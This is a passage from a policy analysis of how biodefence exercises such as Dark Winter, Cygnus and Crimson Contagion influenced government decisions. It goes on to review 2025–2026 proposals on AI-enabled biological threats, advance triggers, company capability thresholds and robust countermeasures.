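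The briefing may well have influenced the order, but the government was already buying vaccine. According to the organisers' own account, the CDC had already contracted for 40 million doses. By March 2002 the contract was for 209 million. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came in between, and either could explain a larger order. The health department's total bioterrorism budget rose from $305 million to $2.98 billion in a year. Lewis Libby, Cheney's chief of staff, called the briefing dramatic but said "we were well on this road already", according to The Nation's *Germ Boys and Yes Men*. Dark Winter may have made the purchase faster or bigger, but nobody has shown by how much.

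The evidence is weaker still for the smallpox vaccination programme that President George W. Bush announced in December 2002. The plan was to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally any member of the public who insisted. The National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* reports that in June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers had recommended vaccinating only a small group, which their chairman put at up to 20,000 people. They accepted 500,000 in October, after newspapers had reported that officials were planning on that number, but never endorsed going further. The CDC's director attributed the increase to the possibility of war. The chapter does not mention Dark Winter, but this is only weak evidence that the exercise had no effect, since little is public about how the most senior officials made their decisions.

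People closest to the exercise also drew different conclusions from it. Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of the federal emergency agency, opposed mass vaccination from inside the health department while Cheney's office pressed for it. D. A. Henderson, the founder of the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to design Dark Winter, opposed widespread vaccination on safety grounds. Their position was consistent with the exercise, because running out of vaccine in a scenario is a reason to stockpile more but is little help in deciding whether to give people a vaccine with known risks before any attack.

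By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had volunteered, close to the number Lane had wanted to vaccinate from the start. The National Academies found that the government had never fully explained its reasons for the programme to the state and local health agencies that had to carry it out.

A sponsor who wants to know whether an exercise has any effect can ask each department, before the first session, to write down what it intends to buy or change over the next year. A year later, someone compares these plans with what happened and asks the officials responsible for any differences why they changed their minds. Their answers will not be perfectly reliable, but they are better evidence of the exercise's effect than the fact that a change came after it.

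### Lessons that officials recorded and did not use

An exercise can also produce accurate findings that have little effect. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which about 950 people spent three days responding to an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that the government had completed work on only eight of them when the coronavirus arrived. One reason was that officials had switched to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The government did not publish the report until October 2020.

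The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described a shortage of money, trouble supplying protective equipment, and confusion over which federal agency was in charge. All three problems returned within six months, during the COVID-19 response. In March 2020 the government moved leadership of that response from the health department to the emergency agency.

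Exercises had revealed some of these shortages long before. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, describes an American exercise in 2000 in which a city ran short of ventilators, staff, beds and medicines within days. Friedrichs (2026), in *American Biodefense*, finds that the United States has not fully funded or implemented any of its biodefence plans since 1996.

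The benefits of acting on these lessons are easy to exaggerate, because both exercises were about influenza, and plans for influenza did not include testing and tracing millions of people. But the disputes over authority and the lack of equipment would have mattered in almost any outbreak.

Lessons like these need a person responsible, money and a deadline, and work on them has to continue when the next urgent problem arises. Before it runs its exercise, the ministry could set aside part of its budget for acting on the findings. A year later, it could check whether anyone had used the lesson by rerunning the move in which its officials got stuck. The rerun would show whether the police now know if they may ask an AI company for a customer's conversations.

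### Policy on AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have acted on AI and biology since 2025, but no public document seems to trace a major measure to a particular exercise. The RAND commentary about Casagrande mentions two of these policies. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes defensive measures, including requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy from DNA suppliers that check orders and customers. The UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review prioritises chemical and biological defence, and the £165 million for AI and biosecurity followed in October 2026. That month, President Donald Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company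 boards, which mostly lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Research groups have published many proposals. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that RAND and the organisation Helena held in Washington in January. The 22 participants worked in small teams to devise measures for different parts of the problem, such as AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance. They noted what each measure depended on, how it might fail and who would have to carry it out. The resulting options and preliminary plans are useful to a ministry looking for ideas, but the report does not show that any of them works or that anyone has adopted one.

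Three sets of proposals followed that summer:

- **July.** The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the update to its Apollo Program, made AI the programme's sixteenth technology priority after a public meeting in June. It calls for six kinds of investment, including disease surveillance, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and secure facilities for testing models before release.
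- **August, from RAND.** A report set out nine measures that would work in layers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They would limit access to the most dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers, partly through better public health.
- **August, from Harvard.** Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want legally required biosecurity tests for high-risk AI systems, compulsory checks by DNA suppliers, and a fund for early warning that releases emergency money automatically.

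These proposals agree on many measures, including better surveillance and safeguards on both AI models and biological materials. Their agreement is weaker evidence of support for these measures than it would be if the reports were independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Steph Guerra was lead author on RAND's August report and co-wrote the account of the January workshop. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, lead author on that account, had already helped choose seven priority measures in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025). Beth Cameron, who led the report on the 2020 Munich exercise, contributed to Harvard's report. Panjabi sits on the Bipartisan Commission and repeats its call for tracing tools.

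They also differ on whether measures should be mandatory. Harvard's group wants binding rules, while the accord is voluntary. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening had not advanced between January and October. The commission notes that no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model, but its own list consists of investments. It supports its case with trials in which AI improved people's written plans, and omits the laboratory trial in which AI made no clear difference. A ministry considering restrictions on AI models should look at both kinds of trial.

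### Triggers that officials agree on in advance

Panjabi gives a first-hand example of preparation affecting a decision. In 2023 the White House Situation Room reported that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already defined an emergency as sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised waiting. Having this definition in advance prevented a false alarm and would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

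Panjabi wants similar rules for AI and proposes three triggers:

1. Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement.
2. Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory.
3. AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

These triggers are a better starting point than "AI answered a dangerous question" because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. But they are less complete than the bird flu rule, under which the trigger would have led to a briefing and then to decisions about billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Panjabi pairs the AI triggers with independent testing, tracing tools and wider screening. A government needs most of these in place beforehand to notice that a trigger has occurred, and it would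 still have to decide what to do next.

The triggers also need numerical thresholds. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 69% of novices with AI kept cells alive, compared with 55% of those without it. Without a threshold, officials could argue for months about whether that result satisfies the first trigger.

Statistical significance would be a poor substitute for a numerical threshold. If the ministry promised to act only when a trial of 153 people found a significant effect, it would fail to act almost two times in three when AI had doubled the share of novices who completed all the core tasks. To detect such a doubling four times in five, a trial would need roughly 600 to 700 people. The ministry could pay for a larger trial or act on the estimate itself, for example when the most likely effect is a doubling and the data do not rule out more.

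Each trigger should also come with an action that officials have rehearsed. RAND's playbooks are one place to record these actions. The automatic emergency funding that Harvard proposes would remove another cause of delay, and the regular exercises it proposes would show whether the people named in a plan know what to do.

### Company thresholds and estimated risk

AI companies already use a form of trigger. A company starts from a threat scenario, such as a science graduate trying to make a known weapon, and asks what is stopping that person today. It then defines the help that would remove the obstacle, chooses tests of whether a model can provide that help, and promises stronger safeguards if a model passes. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds follow this pattern but start from different scenarios.

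A company can apply an "if-then" threshold without knowing how likely an attack is. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop alongside the Paris AI summit of February 2025, presents such thresholds as usable when nobody can quantify the full risk. The risk is hard to quantify because, according to RAND's publication of the same title, scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable the leading models are or how much biological harm they could enable.

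A threshold is based only on what an AI can do, but risk also depends on the people who might use it and the obstacles they face. In GovAI's risk model, for example, the estimated risk falls tenfold if attempts are ten times rarer, even though the AI passes the same tests.

Access matters too, because the same model poses very different risks with and without biology filters. Risk can also rise while every model stays below the threshold, for instance if a fairly capable one becomes free to download and many more people try to use it.

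Harvard's group proposes federal rules for models that exceed defined levels of computing power and biological capability. If a legislature adopted a company's threshold for such rules, it would also be accepting the scenario behind that threshold. For instance, filters that Anthropic had designed with novices in mind did little to stop specialists working on venoms and toxins. Before a ministry puts a threshold into a regulation, it should ask which actor the threshold was written for, what test result would cross it, what must happen next and who decides. Panjabi similarly complains that even if Bill Gates was right to warn that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks in 2026, nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen.

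### Writing a recommendation that people can check

"The government should strengthen screening against AI-enabled threats" is hard to disagree with and almost impossible to carry out. The ministry's version could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Recommendation: require suppliers to check customers and orders |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A small group still has to buy some of its material from a commercial supplier |
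| Actor affected | Small groups and lone individuals, with little effect on states or on scientists who already have the material |
| Cost to legitimate research | The checks delay 2,000 of 100,000 orders a year by two days each |
| Owner | The head of biosecurity regulation, who has money for reviewing delayed orders and reports to parliament after a year |
| What would change it | A red team finds theft easier than buying, or the checks delay more than 5,000 orders a year |

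A critic can now challenge each part separately. A biologist might know that laboratories already share most of their material with each other, which would undermine the assumption. A university might reply that a two-day wait is enough to ruin an experiment. The delays add up to 4,000 days a year, nearly all of them for honest researchers, and the ministry can ask whether exempting well-known laboratories would halve that.

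Authors are most often vague about how much their recommendations would hinder research. Guerra told Axios that openly available biological data, much of it from universities, worries her more than the data companies keep private, but restricting it could slow science. She proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. Participants in the 2025 Munich exercise favoured something similar for design tools. This is a reasonable compromise if approval takes days, but if it takes months, small laboratories and those in poorer countries will probably suffer most. The recommendation should therefore include a time limit for approval.

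A recommendation can also put too many agencies in charge. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose making biotechnology a critical infrastructure sector led jointly by three federal departments. All three have relevant expertise, but Crimson Contagion showed that even two agencies expecting to lead can cause confusion. The Bipartisan Commission, by contrast, doesn't say who should be responsible for any of its six investments or what they would cost.

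The last row of the table should contain something that officials can observe within a few years. The ministry can measure how many suppliers comply, how long honest customers wait, and whether reviewers follow up on the orders that suppliers report. The absence of attacks is not a suitable measure, because attacks are so rare that there would probably be none with or without the checks.

### Finding measures that help in several scenarios

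Since nobody knows which scenario is closest to the truth, the ministry should look first for measures that would help in several. It can list its options against its scenarios in a table and judge how much each option would help in each scenario. The last column shows whether the measure would still be useful if AI gave attackers no help.

| Measure | Small group buys material | Insider steals material | State programme | Natural outbreak | Useful if AI adds nothing? |
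|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | Much | None | Little | None | Yes |
| Laboratory security | None | Much | None | None | Yes |
| Chatbot safeguards | Some | Little | Little | None | No |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Some | Some | Some | Much | Yes |
| Tracing an outbreak's origin | Some | Some | Much | Some | Yes |
| Faster vaccines and treatments | Some | Some | Some | Much | Yes |

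The last three measures help in every scenario, but they work only after people have started to fall ill. Order checks and laboratory security each help in fewer scenarios, but together they cover both routes a small group might take before an attack. A sensible package would include measures from both sets.

Chatbot safeguards rank lowest in this table, but they may still be worthwhile. AI companies pay for most of them, and the safeguards would matter much more if AI greatly helped novices. The ministry could make its support for stricter safeguards depend on a trigger.

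*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) selects seven measures based on their feasibility and likely impact. At least two of them, enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment and improving the surveillance and tracing of outbreaks, would be worth having without any AI threat. The value of others, such as rewards for people who report safety flaws in AI models, depends much more on how dangerous the models are.

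The ministry should not convert the words in the table into scores and add them up. A measure rated "much" against a state programme could save far more lives than one rated "much" against a thief. The table also leaves out the price of each measure and how the attacker would react, which a game model handles better. It is safer to have several people fill in the table separately and compare their answers. Where they disagree, the ministry can check whether changing the entry would change what it buys, and spend its research money only on the entries that would.
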